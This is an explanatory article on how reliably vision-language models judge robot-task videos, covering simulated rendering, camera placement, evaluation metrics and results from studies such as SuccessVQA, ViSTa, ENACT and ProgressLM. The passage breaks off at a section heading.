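# How reliable are vision-language models as judges of video unlike their training data?

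## What does it mean for a model to judge a video, and for the video to be out of distribution?

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images or video frames and text as input and returns text or a score. Most people know these models as chatbots that can describe a photograph. Robotics researchers also use them as judges. The model receives a recording of a robot or a simulated agent, along with a sentence describing the task, and returns a verdict such as "the task succeeded".

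A single robot-learning experiment can produce thousands of attempts, and using a model to decide which ones worked is cheaper than using people. In *FailBench*, Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) list four current uses for such a judge. Its verdict can be the reward in reinforcement learning, which shifts the robot's control program (its policy) towards behaviour that passes. The verdict can also be used to filter training data, keeping only the attempts that passed, to rank competing policies, or to decide during monitoring whether the robot should try again. They note that in all four uses the rest of the system treats the verdict as ground truth, and that developers rarely examine the judge closely before they build it in.

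That habit is riskier when the footage is unfamiliar. These models learn largely from material on the web, but a judge may have to assess a crude simulator rendering or video from an oddly placed laboratory camera. How reliable its verdicts are on such videos depends partly on how it turns a video into a verdict.

### From recording to verdict

An early and still typical formulation is SuccessVQA (VQA stands for visual question answering), from *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors* (2023). Du, Konyushkova and colleagues phrased the task as a yes-or-no question about a short clip, such as "Did the agent successfully place the cactus left of the sofa?" They then fine-tuned (trained further) a three-billion-parameter version of Flamingo to answer such questions, using recordings that people had labelled.

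A model judges a video from a small fraction of its frames. Du and colleagues cut recordings into clips of 211 frames, about seven seconds, and kept eight frames from each. Navasardyan and colleagues gave 32 evenly spaced frames to the models that could not take video directly. If a video lasts two minutes, 32 frames are almost four seconds apart, and a robot could drop a cup and pick it up again between them. According to Google's documentation, its Gemini models sample one frame per second by default and may miss detail in fast action. Some recent Gemini models also have an optional "agentic" mode that loads selected parts of the video at varying frame rates.

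An image encoder then turns each frame into vectors (lists of numbers). *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) describes the common design, in which the encoder cuts the frame into square patches of, say, 16 by 16 pixels, converts each patch into a vector, and passes information between the vectors. The resulting vectors are called visual tokens, and they are the image equivalent of the word fragments that a language model works on. Gemini uses 258 tokens per frame, or 66 at low resolution, which is few for some tasks. Navasardyan and colleagues point out that whether a peg sits properly in its hole may depend on a few dozen pixels, and a single 16-by-16 patch holds 256.

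The next step depends on the type of model. A contrastive model such as CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text, which are trained together to predict which images and texts belong together (*CLIPood*, 2023). To use CLIP as a judge, one encodes a frame as a vector v and a sentence such as "the cup is on the shelf" as a vector t, then computes their cosine similarity, v·t / (|v||t|). The similarity is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Someone still has to choose the threshold above which an attempt counts as a success. The image and sentence are compared only when the similarity is computed, so the sentence cannot direct the image encoder towards the part of the frame that matters.

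A generative model such as GPT or Gemini processes the visual tokens and the question together in one language model, which can relate the words "left of the sofa" to particular patches before it produces any output. Du and colleagues chose this kind of model because they expected the language model to handle new task descriptions better than the CLIP-based rewards of earlier work.

A generative model outputs a probability for every possible next token, and a judge's verdict can be taken either from the text the model writes or directly from those probabilities. *DREAMGEN* (Jang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) scores artificial robot videos from written answers, asking the open model Qwen2.5-VL whether the video followed the instruction and telling it to reply only "0" or "1". *TOPReward* (Chen, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) uses the probabilities instead. Its prompt follows the video with a statement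 that it shows a robot completing the task, and then the words "Decide whether the above statement is True or not." The score is the logarithm of the probability of the token "True". A probability of 0.8 gives −0.22 and 0.05 gives −3.0, so the score keeps differences in confidence that a written "1" or "0" loses. *VLAW* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) counts an attempt as a success only if the probability of "yes" exceeds a threshold, which can be raised to make the judge stricter without retraining it. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) compares "true" with "false" after ten frames.

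The readout can matter a great deal. Chen and colleagues compared TOPReward with an older method, GVL, which shuffles the frames and asks the model to write a progress score for each. They measured how well the scores recovered the true order of the frames in successful attempts, where 1 is perfect. With the same model, Qwen3-VL-8B, GVL's written scores reached 0.32 and TOPReward's token probability reached 0.94. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the readout, because GVL also shuffles the frames, and putting frames in order is easier than judging an outcome. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, on a different collection of recordings, the written scores did better, at 0.57 against 0.43, which Chen and colleagues suspect is due to the chat formatting that Google's interface imposes. Still, a wrong verdict does not prove that the model failed to pick up the fact from the frames, because the readout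 may have failed to capture it.

For a long recording, the judge rules on several clips, and researchers must then combine its answers. For the robot tasks, Du and colleagues counted an episode as a success if the first clip showed the task undone and the last clip showed it done. For the simulated household, they counted an episode as a success if any clip passed. Under that rule, if the judge wrongly passes 5% of clips and its errors are independent, a failed episode of ten clips has a 40% chance of passing.

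### Counting the errors

A judge can make two kinds of error. A false pass is a failure or harmful event that the judge calls a success or harmless. A false alarm is a success or harmless event that the judge calls a failure or harmful. Plain accuracy combines both errors into one number, which is badly misleading when one outcome is much more common than the other.

If 90 of 100 recordings show successes and 10 show failures, a judge that always answers "success" has an accuracy of 90%, even though it misses every failure. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of successes judged correctly and the share of failures judged correctly. For this judge it is (1.00 + 0.00) / 2 = 0.50, the score expected from random guessing. A judge that recognises 81 of the 90 successes and 7 of the 10 failures has a lower accuracy, 88%, but a higher balanced accuracy, (0.90 + 0.70) / 2 = 0.80. Both Du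 and colleagues and Navasardyan and colleagues report balanced accuracy for this reason.

When the judge returns a score, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well that score separates successes from failures without a fixed threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. In the example there are 90 × 10 = 900 such pairs; if the success scores higher in 810 of them, the AUROC is 0.90. Ties count as half, so a judge that gives every recording the same score gets 0.50.

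A judge can have a high AUROC and still give bad verdicts. If every success in some new kind of footage scores 0.4 and every failure scores 0.2, the AUROC is a perfect 1.0. But with the threshold at 0.5, the judge marks every video as a failure, and its balanced accuracy is 0.50. Jang and colleagues found a similar problem when they compared Qwen2.5-VL's pass rates with human pass rates for whole sets of videos. Across four video generators, the correlation was 0.92 on videos of a simulated kitchen, though four points is a small sample. Yet for the best generator, people passed 93.8% of the videos and the judge passed 29.2%. The judge might be good enough to rank the generators, but as a data filter it would discard most of the good videos.

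Calibration error is the average gap between the probability of success a judge assigns and how often success occurs. To calculate it, researchers sort the recordings into bins, usually ten, by assigned probability. They take the gap in each bin between the average assigned probability and the observed frequency of success, then average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of recordings. If 90 of the 100 recordings show successes, a judge that assigns every recording a 90% probability of success has a calibration error of zero but is useless for telling them apart. If the same judge still assigned 90% to every recording in a set with equal numbers of successes and failures, its calibration error would be 0.40.

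### Unlike which data, and in what way?

Footage is out of distribution when it is so unlike the model's training data that we cannot infer the model's accuracy on it from its accuracy on familiar footage. The model may or may not be less accurate on such footage, so we have to test it.

Statisticians distinguish two ways in which data can change, and *OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual definitions. In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), differs between training and test, but the probability of each label given the input, P(y|x), stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model that learned from daytime images and then has to work at night. In a semantic shift, the labels are new. A success judge always has the same two labels, success and failure, so it mostly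 faces covariate shift. For example, a dropped cup is still dropped however the simulator draws it. But a new task also changes the question the judge has to answer.

For video it helps to separate three kinds of unfamiliarity:

- **Rendering:** how the scene is drawn, including textures, colours and lighting.
- **Camera pose:** where the camera stands and which way it points.
- **Content:** what happens in the scene, including the robot, the objects, the task and the manner of failing.

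*A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (2025) makes similar distinctions for the programs that control robots, with separate axes for the look of the scene, the viewpoint and the behaviour. Separating them is useful because a new simulator often changes all three at once, which makes it hard to tell which change caused a drop in accuracy.

The SuccessVQA experiments varied some of these separately. On real videos of a robot arm inserting and removing gears, Du and colleagues trained on a front camera and tested on a back camera. Flamingo's balanced accuracy fell by 5 to 8 percentage points, depending on the task. Specialised image classifiers, which had been better on the familiar view, fell by 11 to 48 points. Adding stray objects to the scene lowered Flamingo's accuracy by at most 4.5 points. In the simulated household, accuracy was 83.4% on familiar material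 and 85.0% on recordings of new agents doing known tasks, but it fell to 59.3% on new tasks.

These results are from 2023 and cover a small 2022 model that needed fine-tuning to work at all. General-purpose models no longer need fine-tuning. The best of the thirteen that Navasardyan and colleagues tested averaged 0.77 on robot recordings without any robotics training.

Fine-tuning also complicates the phrase "unlike the training data". Du and colleagues fine-tuned Flamingo on robot recordings that didn't include the back camera, so that view was new relative to the fine-tuning data. It was perhaps not new relative to the vast collection of other images, from many viewpoints, that Flamingo had learned from earlier. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (2024) describes a third usage, in which work on detecting unfamiliar inputs with CLIP calls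 an image out of distribution if it falls outside a chosen list of classes, whatever CLIP's original training data contained.

### Unfamiliarity is usually a guess

The obvious way to find out whether footage is unfamiliar to a model is to search its training data for something similar. *Grounding Robot Generalization in Training Data via Retrieval-Augmented VLMs* (2026) does this for robot policies, counting a test task as in distribution only if some training example matches it both visually and in the behaviour it requires. Outsiders cannot do this for most leading vision-language models because, as Lin and colleagues observe, the models are either closed or open only in their parameters. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that developers' average transparency score fell from 58 out of 100 to 40 in a year, and that training data were among the things they disclosed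 least.

Intuition is an unreliable guide to what is new to a model. Researchers long tested image models on blurred and noisy photographs, assuming these were new to the models. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched LAION, a large public collection of web images, and easily found the same blur and noise there. They then built stranger distortions and used two further, indirect checks to support the claim that these were less familiar. First, the distance between test images and LAION images, measured on the features of an image encoder, was about 70 for the new distortions and about 40 for the old ones. Second, models did worse on the new set.

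Difficulty is a risky test of whether footage is out of distribution. If we class footage as out of distribution because models score poorly on it, we cannot also use those scores to show that being out of distribution lowers accuracy. Lin and colleagues' benchmark has this problem to a small degree. They used contrastive models' scores to help pick its hard cases, then found that ten current models did worse on them, though they also checked for overlap with open models' training data. Similarity to the training data is also an incomplete guide. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) trained CLIP on curated subsets of LAION and concluded that similarity could not fully explain CLIP's good results.

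Du and colleagues give a small example of how such guesses can mislead. Without fine-tuning, Flamingo scored close to chance in the simulated household and 50%, exactly chance, on real first-person videos of people doing everyday tasks. They found the simulated result unsurprising because the simulation differs so much from Flamingo's original training data. That explanation is plausible, but since Flamingo also failed on real footage, we can't tell from its score in the simulation whether the simulator's rendering did any harm.

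### Footage that does not show the answer

Some errors are unrelated to unfamiliarity and occur because the footage doesn't show the deciding fact. The gripper may hide the peg, the part may slip out between two sampled frames, or success may depend on a contact that no camera could resolve. For RoboJev, Chen had one person label 200 videos from public robot collections, and the outcome was ambiguous in 65 of them. People are also imperfect judges of clearer footage. In the simulated household, Du and colleagues put human balanced accuracy at around 88% because raters disagreed, so Flamingo's 83.4% was only about five points below human accuracy.

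A rough test is to show a careful person exactly the frames that the judge received. If the person can tell what happened and the judge cannot, the judge is at fault, and unfamiliar footage is one of several possible causes. If the person cannot tell either, the frames lack the necessary information, and another camera or more frames might help, but more training on similar footage will not. Unfamiliar footage and missing information often occur together. For example, moving a camera can produce a view unlike anything in the training data and also put the robot's arm in front of the object, and it is impossible to tell from the accuracy figure alone which of these caused the error.

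## Do judges do worse on simulated footage than on real footage?

The best evidence that a simulator's rendering can make a judge less reliable comes from *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues, 2023). The paper used CLIP, rather than a hand-written reward function, to teach a simulated humanoid robot to kneel. At every time step, CLIP compared the current frame with the sentence "a humanoid robot kneeling", and a closer match earned a higher reward. The trained robot succeeded in 36% of attempts with the simulator's standard rendering and in 91% with more realistic textures.

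Newer generative models seem much less sensitive to how a simulator draws a scene, although few tests have changed the drawing and nothing else.

### Teaching a robot to kneel

The reward is the cosine similarity between the frame's vector v and the goal sentence's vector g. With both scaled to length 1, it is

R = v · g

A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trained the robot's policy for ten million time steps to maximize this reward. CLIP scored each frame separately, so the reward depended on the robot's pose but not on how it moved.

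The simulator has no built-in score for kneeling, so a person had to decide whether the training had worked. One rater, also an author of the paper, watched recordings of the trained robot, each 100 time steps long. A recording counted as a success if the robot spent at least half of it kneeling with both knees on the floor.

Rocamonde and colleagues recoloured the robot and background in the standard footage to look more realistic, then replaced the standard camera, which moves with the robot, with a fixed one angled slightly downwards. The new colours alone raised success from 36% to 91%, and adding the new camera raised it to 100%. They concluded that the textures were crucial and the camera less so, but the camera change could add at most nine points, and the comparison doesn't include the new camera with the old textures. They also mention that the original camera could make some tasks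 impossible to evaluate, which is a problem of missing information rather than unfamiliar footage.

These percentages measure the trained robot's success rather than the accuracy of CLIP's verdicts, and success can change sharply when accuracy changes only slightly. Rocamonde and colleagues used four CLIP models of increasing size to train robots to kneel. The success rate was 0% with the three smaller models and 100% with the largest. They also had a person label frames as kneeling or not kneeling, and calculated the correlation ρ between those labels and CLIP's rewards. They converted this into a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 when the rewards follow the labels perfectly. Unlike the success rate, the distance improved smoothly as the models grew. A slightly better reward can therefore sometimes take a robot from never succeeding to always succeeding, so the rise from 36% to 91% could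 reflect either a small or a large improvement in CLIP's scores.

We can't blame every failure on rendering, because the smaller models failed even with the realistic textures and the better camera. Under those conditions, the largest model taught the robot five of eight poses perfectly, including the splits and the lotus position, but success was 64% for "hands on hips" and 0% for both "arms crossed" and "standing on one leg". Rocamonde and colleagues suspect that CLIP couldn't distinguish the two arm positions from ordinary standing. They think standing on one leg may be impossible for this robot because its feet are round.

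### A mountain that looks like a mountain

The same researchers ran a second test on MountainCar, a standard task in which a car must climb out of a valley to a flag. The usual rendering is a bare line drawing. The researchers made another version with textures on the mountain and the car, and plotted CLIP's reward against the car's position in both versions.

On the line drawing, the reward was highest in roughly the right place but varied so irregularly elsewhere that an agent would have had trouble learning from it. On the textured version, the reward could rise steadily towards the peak, much like the slope of the hill, but this also required a correction to the formula, called goal-baseline regularisation.

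The correction addresses the fact that a frame's vector carries plenty of information that has nothing to do with the task, such as the colour of the sky. It uses a second sentence that describes the scene without the goal. For MountainCar the goal sentence was "a car at the peak of the mountain, next to the yellow flag" and the baseline sentence was "a car in the mountain". Let b be the baseline sentence's vector, also of length 1. Draw the straight line through b and g, and let p be the point on that line closest to the frame's vector v. The corrected reward is

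R = 1 − ½ |αp + (1 − α)v − g|²

where α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the correction. At α = 0 this is the original reward, because |v − g|² equals 2 − 2(v · g) for vectors of length 1. At α = 1 only the frame's position along the line from "a car in the mountain" to "a car at the peak" affects the reward. Two frames that differ only in some direction at right angles to that line, perhaps because the sky changed, then get the same reward. The line may miss something relevant, though, and most intermediate values of α worked better than either extreme.

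With the textures, agents learned to reach the flag every time for most values of α. Without them, Rocamonde and colleagues could not train a successful agent at all, so the correction could not make up for the missing textures. They obtained the kneeling results with α = 0, so the correction does not explain those either. When they did apply it to kneeling, it brought the rewards closer to the human labels, mostly for the smaller models. It did not help the robot learn the three poses it had failed to master.

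They conjecture that CLIP works better on photorealistic scenes because these are closer to its training data. Both experiments fit that explanation, but their CartPole result shows that an abstract drawing doesn't always make CLIP fail. In CartPole, a cart has to balance a pole, and they kept the task's simple standard graphics. CLIP's reward was highest when the pole was upright, and the agents learned the task perfectly.

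One possible explanation is that the CartPole drawing shows a pole on a cart, whereas the plain MountainCar drawing shows only a curve, although the goal sentence mentions a mountain. The textures made the scene look more like a photograph, but they also added a recognisable mountain. A goal sentence that described the line drawing might have helped show which of these changes mattered. Rocamonde and colleagues did not test this, because they used the first sentences they thought of for every task. The humanoid's new colours raise a similar question, since they may have made its limbs easier to see against the background.

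There is good evidence that rendering matters for contrastive models of that period. In the kneeling test, the colours changed while the task, model and camera stayed the same, and the effect was large. But the evidence comes from one research group and two environments, relies on a measure that can exaggerate small differences, and doesn't establish that distance from the training data was the cause.

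### The same chores in a real and a virtual home

A year later, Wybitul, Gunter and colleagues (2024) followed up on the earlier paper's conjecture in *ViSTa Dataset*, comparing real and simulated footage more directly. The dataset contains over 4,000 videos, each with a description of what happens in it. More than 3,000 show a virtual home and 53 come from the game Minecraft. The researchers filmed more than 900 others in the real world, including 810 that reproduce tasks from the virtual home.

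ViSTa tests how well a model matches videos with descriptions. A video might show someone heating a banana in a microwave, and a wrong description might be that the person put the banana in without turning the microwave on. The model scores every description in the set, and the one with the highest score counts as its answer. The tasks range from a single action to sequences of eight.

Wybitul and colleagues tested two contrastive models, CLIP and ViCLIP, and one generative model, GPT-4o. For CLIP, they averaged the vectors of 32 frames, which discards the order of events. ViCLIP, which is smaller and built for video, took eight frames. GPT-4o received 16 frames and described each one in writing. It then scored the candidate descriptions using only that text, not the frames.

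On single-action tasks, all three models did better on real footage than on footage from the virtual home, especially when they had to recognise an action and not just an object. Wybitul and colleagues hypothesise that this is because the simulations are further from the models' training data. The Minecraft videos should be even less familiar to the models, but there were too few of them to conclude much about longer tasks.

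The real and virtual tests differ in more than their rendering, which weakens this inference. The real tests often offer fewer options. When the question is which object someone picked up from a counter, a model chooses from 18 descriptions for the real videos and 40 for the virtual ones. For objects picked up from a table, the numbers are 6 and 12.

That doesn't explain the gap on actions by itself, because many of the individual action tests have the same number of options in both settings: five for heating, four for cooling and two for slicing. But the mix of tests is very different. In 21 of the 33 real action tests, the model only has to choose between a description of someone picking an object up and one of someone putting it down, compared with 5 of the 29 virtual tests. In total, 29 of the real tests have two options, compared with 14 of the virtual ones. If every test counts equally,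 random guessing would be right about 47% of the time on the real action tests and 38% on the virtual ones, so part of the gap between the averages could exist even if rendering made no difference.

The real and virtual footage may also differ in how clearly they show the answer. The researchers checked that the real videos contained enough information for a person to answer every question correctly, but they produced the virtual videos automatically by cutting up recordings from an older collection called ALFRED. The simulator behind these recordings also simplifies events. When an agent cuts an apple, for example, the whole apple instantly turns into slices. A model may have trouble with this because of what happens in the scene, not because of how the simulator draws it.

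Wybitul and colleagues made one much closer comparison. They took nine videos from another simulator, Habitat, in which an agent picks one of three objects from a cluttered table, and recreated them in real life with similar movements, camera angles and background objects. None of the three models made a mistake on the real videos, but each made at least one on the virtual videos.

This is the right kind of test, but nine pairs are too few. If virtual videos were no harder than real ones, a model that made one mistake on the 18 videos would have an even chance of making it on a virtual one. If all three models made one mistake each, independently, all three would fall on virtual videos one time in eight, and more often if the same videos were hard for every model. More than one mistake per model would be stronger evidence. Nine correct answers out of nine are also compatible with a true error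 rate as high as 28%.

Like the kneeling experiment, ViSTa found that these older models did worse on simulated footage than on real footage. It adds little evidence about why, and only weak evidence that rendering alone would make a generative model such as GPT-4o judge less accurately.

### Newer judges on simulated footage

More recent results don't show the same gap. The best model that Navasardyan and colleagues tested had an average balanced accuracy of 0.76 on real recordings and 0.77 on simulated ones. GPT-4o, which had done worse on ViSTa's virtual home, scored 0.69 on real recordings and 0.68 on simulated ones. In *Robot-Factored World Models via Robot Rendering* (2026), GPT-5.4 agreed with a simulator's success labels on 81.6% of 256 simulated clips. GPT-5 did similarly well on real robot clips in *OSCAR* (2026), where it matched human labels on 78 out of 100.

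Like ViSTa's, these comparisons use different tasks for the simulated and real recordings, and the first includes only two simulated collections. The difference in tasks could hide a gap here, rather than create one as in ViSTa, because easier simulated tasks could make up for a loss due to rendering. Ruling that out requires a test that keeps the events and questions the same and changes only the picture.

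### Changing the rendering and nothing else

*ENACT* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can put events in order, using recordings of a robot doing household chores in a simulator called BEHAVIOR. In one version, the model receives a starting image, a list of actions in the correct order and a shuffled set of later images, which it has to arrange to match the actions. In the other, the images are in order and the model has to arrange the actions. This task differs from judging success but depends on a similar skill, since the model has to recognise what changed from one image to the next.

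The same scenes appeared in four versions. The default used ray tracing, which follows the paths of light rays. A cruder version switched off reflections and several other lighting effects, and a finer one used path tracing, which models light more faithfully. For the fourth, the image generator GPT-image-1 redrew the frames to look like photographs, with instructions not to change any object or movement. Each version had 300 questions, with sequences of three, six or nine images.

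Neither GPT-5 mini nor the open model InternVL3.5-241B did significantly better or worse with any of the renderings (p ≥ 0.2 throughout), and the differences were small.

Wang and colleagues also recoloured the robot, in the closest modern equivalent of the kneeling test. They made it white, gave it a human skin tone, or changed its colour at random in every frame. Accuracy changed by less than five percentage points in each case, and the differences were again not significant. Footage of a robot that keeps changing colour can't be common in any model's training data, yet neither model did noticeably worse on it.

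They then filmed real scenes in a kitchen, at a dinner table and at a workspace, and wrote 960 questions about them for InternVL3.5-241B. The scores below are the percentage of neighbouring steps that the model put in the right order.

| Images in sequence | Ordering images, simulated | Ordering images, real | Ordering actions, simulated | Ordering actions, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75.8 | 80.0 | 82.3 | 90.0 |
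| 6 | 45.9 | 49.0 | 53.4 | 57.7 |
| 9 | 27.9 | 26.9 | 34.1 | 31.0 |

The model did a little better on real footage for short sequences and a little worse for long ones. Wang and colleagues conclude that there is no significant gap, which seems fair, although there were only 60 real questions for each combination of length and task. The advantage of about eight points for real footage on the shortest action sequences deserves some attention because those questions are the easiest, so other difficulties are least likely to hide an effect of rendering. But the real scenes also contained different objects and events, so rendering might not be the reason.

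The controlled rendering test could also have missed a small effect. It detected a 13-point fall for GPT-5 mini when the researchers raised the camera, but it could easily have missed a fall of four or five points. The researchers compared the renderings as though each had different questions, although the questions were the same. Comparing the answers question by question would have made small differences easier to detect. People put about 95% of the steps in the right order, far more than the models managed on long sequences. Because rendering made no clear difference, Wang and colleagues conclude that the models struggle to follow several steps of interaction, and that this, not the realism of the images, holds them back. A model with that difficulty might gain little from more realistic images, but a stronger model might gain more.

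*Does VLA Even Know the Basics?* (2026) reports a similar result for robot policies, which are programs that control robots. Replacing a simulator's default backgrounds and textures with ones matched to real scenes had only a limited effect on how well the policies did. This is only indirect evidence about judges, since the policies were controlling robots rather than judging video.

The evidence therefore suggests that an ordinary three-dimensional simulator's rendering reduces the accuracy of current generative models little, if at all. A loss of a few points is possible, but one as large as in the kneeling experiment looks unlikely. However, none of these studies trained a robot on the newer models' judgments, and training could magnify a small loss.

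### Cruder drawings

Even the least realistic version in the ENACT test was a ray-traced picture of a furnished home, much closer to a photograph than the line drawing in MountainCar. The results therefore don't show how a current model would perform on a very crude simulator.

The most relevant test of judges used recordings of small grid worlds, where an agent moves between coloured squares. In *Towards Reliable VLM Judges*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) changed the style, noise or timing of the recordings. The changes corrected some verdicts and made others wrong, and none of the 180 comparisons remained statistically significant after they adjusted for the number of tests.

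Experiments with still images give mixed results. *GSM8K-V* (2025) presents school maths problems as pictures in two cartoon styles and a realistic one. GPT-4o solved 27.3% and 28.9% of the problems in the cartoon styles and 29.7% in the realistic style. GLM-4.5V, an open model, did worse in the realistic style, solving 25.7% compared with 28.1% and 26.5% in the cartoon styles. The scores of the two Qwen models tested varied by less than a percentage point. With scores this low, most of the errors must have causes other than style, so the test could easily miss a modest effect of style.

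*LaViSA* (2026) did find a difference. It tests whether a model can use a picture to work out which of two meanings an ambiguous sentence has. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model tested, did better with photorealistic pictures than with cartoons. *LaViSA* offers the same explanation that Rocamonde and colleagues gave for CLIP, that such models learn mostly from natural images. Here too the explanation is only a suggestion, since a cartoon may also show the deciding detail less clearly. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a recent model will interpret a crude drawing as accurately as a photograph.

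## What happens when the camera is in an unusual place?

Moving the camera can make a model's judgments less accurate in two ways. The new view may hide the fact that the judgment depends on, or it may show that fact clearly but from an angle the model interprets badly. More capable models seem to handle unusual angles better, but they still can't see what the camera didn't record.

Camera position may matter more to current models than rendering does. In the ENACT test, raising the camera lowered GPT-5 mini's score by 13 percentage points, while no change in rendering made a significant difference. But neither this result nor those of the camera changes in the Flamingo and kneeling experiments show whether a view hid something or just looked strange. Finding out would require checking what each camera showed.

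### When the camera misses the outcome

In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) examined 1,117 videos of real robots, filmed by up to three cameras at once. They labelled each view by whether it gave sufficient, partial or insufficient evidence to judge the task. About a third of the views (374) gave only partial evidence, so this problem is common even in ordinary laboratory set-ups.

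The researchers then took 347 videos with reduced evidence and compared each with a view of the same attempt that showed enough to judge progress. The judges had to track whether the robot was getting closer to finishing the task or further from it. The general-purpose models scored one frame per second for task completion, from 0 to 100, and the researchers checked whether the scores rose and fell with the robot's actual progress.

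The results are macro-F1 scores, which average the F1 scores for the two classes, "rising" and "falling". F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. For "falling", precision is the share of the judge's "falling" answers that are right, and recall is the share of real falls that it identifies. About 90% of the changes in the full collection are rises, so a program that always answers "rising" gets an F1 of about 0.95 for "rising" and 0 for "falling", which gives a macro-F1 of 0.474.

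Macro-F1 was lower on the reduced views for 24 of the 26 judges. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 0.618 to 0.557 and GPT-6.1 Sol from 0.559 to 0.491. In one recording, a robot opens a drawer, puts a bottle opener inside and closes it. From the front camera, Claude Opus 5.5 gave the finished task a completion score of 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. From the wrist camera, which faced the front of the drawer and did not show the bottle opener going in, it gave the same task 0.04.

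A person who saw only the wrist video would probably say they couldn't tell, but the judges had no way to give that answer. Liang and colleagues also tried 22 views that showed nothing of the task. When the models had to choose between progress and regress for two neighbouring frames, six of the seven general-purpose models reported progress on 55% to 99% of the changes. When the models scored the whole sequence instead, their scores hardly moved. A flat score is about as close to "I don't know" as that format allows, so part of the false confidence came from how the researchers asked the question.

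Comparing sufficient and reduced views keeps the events the same, but it doesn't completely isolate the effect of missing evidence, because the two cameras also had different angles. GPT-6.1 Sol, comparing pairs of frames, improved by 0.086 when it received all three views of an attempt, even where each view was sufficient alone. This hints that something besides missing evidence matters.

Extra cameras gave a similar benefit in another test. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025) introduced a judge trained on robot data and tested whether it could sort 180 real attempts at stacking blocks, folding a T-shirt and clearing a desk into successes, partial successes and failures. The judge's accuracy was 83.9% with one view and 92.8% with several, a difference of about 16 attempts. The researchers attributed the difference to moments when something blocked one of the cameras.

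Without labels like those of Liang and colleagues, it's hard to know which camera's score is right. *RMTL* (2026) shows one moment of a simulated task from six fixed cameras, and the model's scores for the six pictures differ substantially. The researchers use the average score as the robot's reward. Averaging reduces some of the differences, but it gives a picture that doesn't show the object as much weight as one that does.

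### The trouble with the wrist camera

Many robots carry a camera on the wrist, which gives a close view of the gripper but moves constantly and often misses the rest of the scene. *RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) found that giving a judge this extra view made its judgments worse.

Their recordings came from a video generator, not real robots. The generator predicted what two fixed cameras and a wrist camera would see as a robot policy acted, and GPT-4o, a model from 2024, scored the result from 0 to 5. The researchers ranked eight policies by these scores and used Spearman's rank correlation to compare the ranking with one from real-world trials. The correlation is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and around 0 when they are unrelated.

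The correlation was 0.970 when GPT-4o was instructed to judge success from the fixed cameras and use the wrist view only to spot the video generator's mistakes, such as a vanishing object. It fell to 0.862 when the model was instructed to use all three views equally. Both prompts describe the same three-view frames but differ in their instructions for using the wrist view.

Jeon and colleagues explain that the generator made more visual errors in the wrist view because that camera moves quickly and shows the moments of contact. If so, the judge had trouble with bad footage rather than an unfamiliar angle, and the result may not carry over to real wrist cameras. The drop is also less dramatic than it looks, because with eight policies, moving one by three places in an otherwise perfect ranking lowers the correlation to 0.857.

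*ROVER* (2025) reports the opposite pattern. In its tests, every method tracked a robot's progress better with the wrist view than with fixed cameras to the robot's left and right. The researchers suspect that the object or the gripper was hidden from the fixed cameras at times. Whether wrist cameras help therefore seems to depend on what they show in a particular task and how clean the video is.

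### The same task from another angle

*ProgressLM* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of how models handle a change of camera angle. It showed models a demonstration of a robot task as a series of key frames, each marked with how much of the task was complete. The models had to estimate, as a percentage, how far the task had progressed in a single picture taken partway through. That picture came from the same camera as the demonstration in the same-view questions, and from a different camera in the cross-view questions.

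They used two main measures:

- **Score error** is the normalised distance between the estimated and the true progress, so lower is better.
- **Rank correlation** is Spearman's correlation between the estimated and true progress over the pictures from one recording, averaged over recordings. They report it out of 100, where 100 means that the model put every picture in the right order.

A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. If the true values are 20%, 50% and 80% and the model answers 40%, 70% and 95%, the order is correct but every score is too high.

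| Model | Score error, same view | Score error, cross-view | Rank correlation, same view | Rank correlation, cross-view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 14.6 | 20.5 | 89.4 | 89.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 19.8 | 21.1 | 84.1 | 89.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 15.9 | 21.9 | 88.3 | 77.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 19.1 | 25.2 | 81.7 | 61.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 16.8 | 30.9 | 83.9 | 50.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 21.4 | 45.7 | 72.9 | 29.4 |

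GPT-5's scores became less accurate when the camera view differed from the demonstration's, but it ordered the pictures just as well. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open model that had done nearly as well when the views matched, lost much of its ability to order them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that many models rely on how similar two pictures look. This works when the views match, because the demonstration frame that looks most like the picture is usually also the closest in progress.

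A second experiment makes it unlikely that hidden objects explain the drop for the larger Qwen models. The researchers changed the prompt so that the model first had to find the demonstration step closest to the picture, then decide whether the picture came before or after that step. Qwen2.5-VL-72B's cross-view rank correlation rose from 50.7 to 77.1, while its same-view correlation fell slightly to 78.9. The pictures hadn't changed, so they must have contained most of what the model needed to put them in order.

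The two sets of questions are not exact pairs, and the overall averages imply that nearly three quarters of the questions were cross-view. GPT-5 mini's rank correlation was five points higher on the cross-view questions, which a change of camera can hardly explain, so differences of a few points may not mean much. "Cross-view" means only that the camera position differed from the demonstration's, not that it was unusual. A judge that receives a recording and a sentence, but no demonstration, doesn't have to match two camera views.

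### Can models work out where the camera went?

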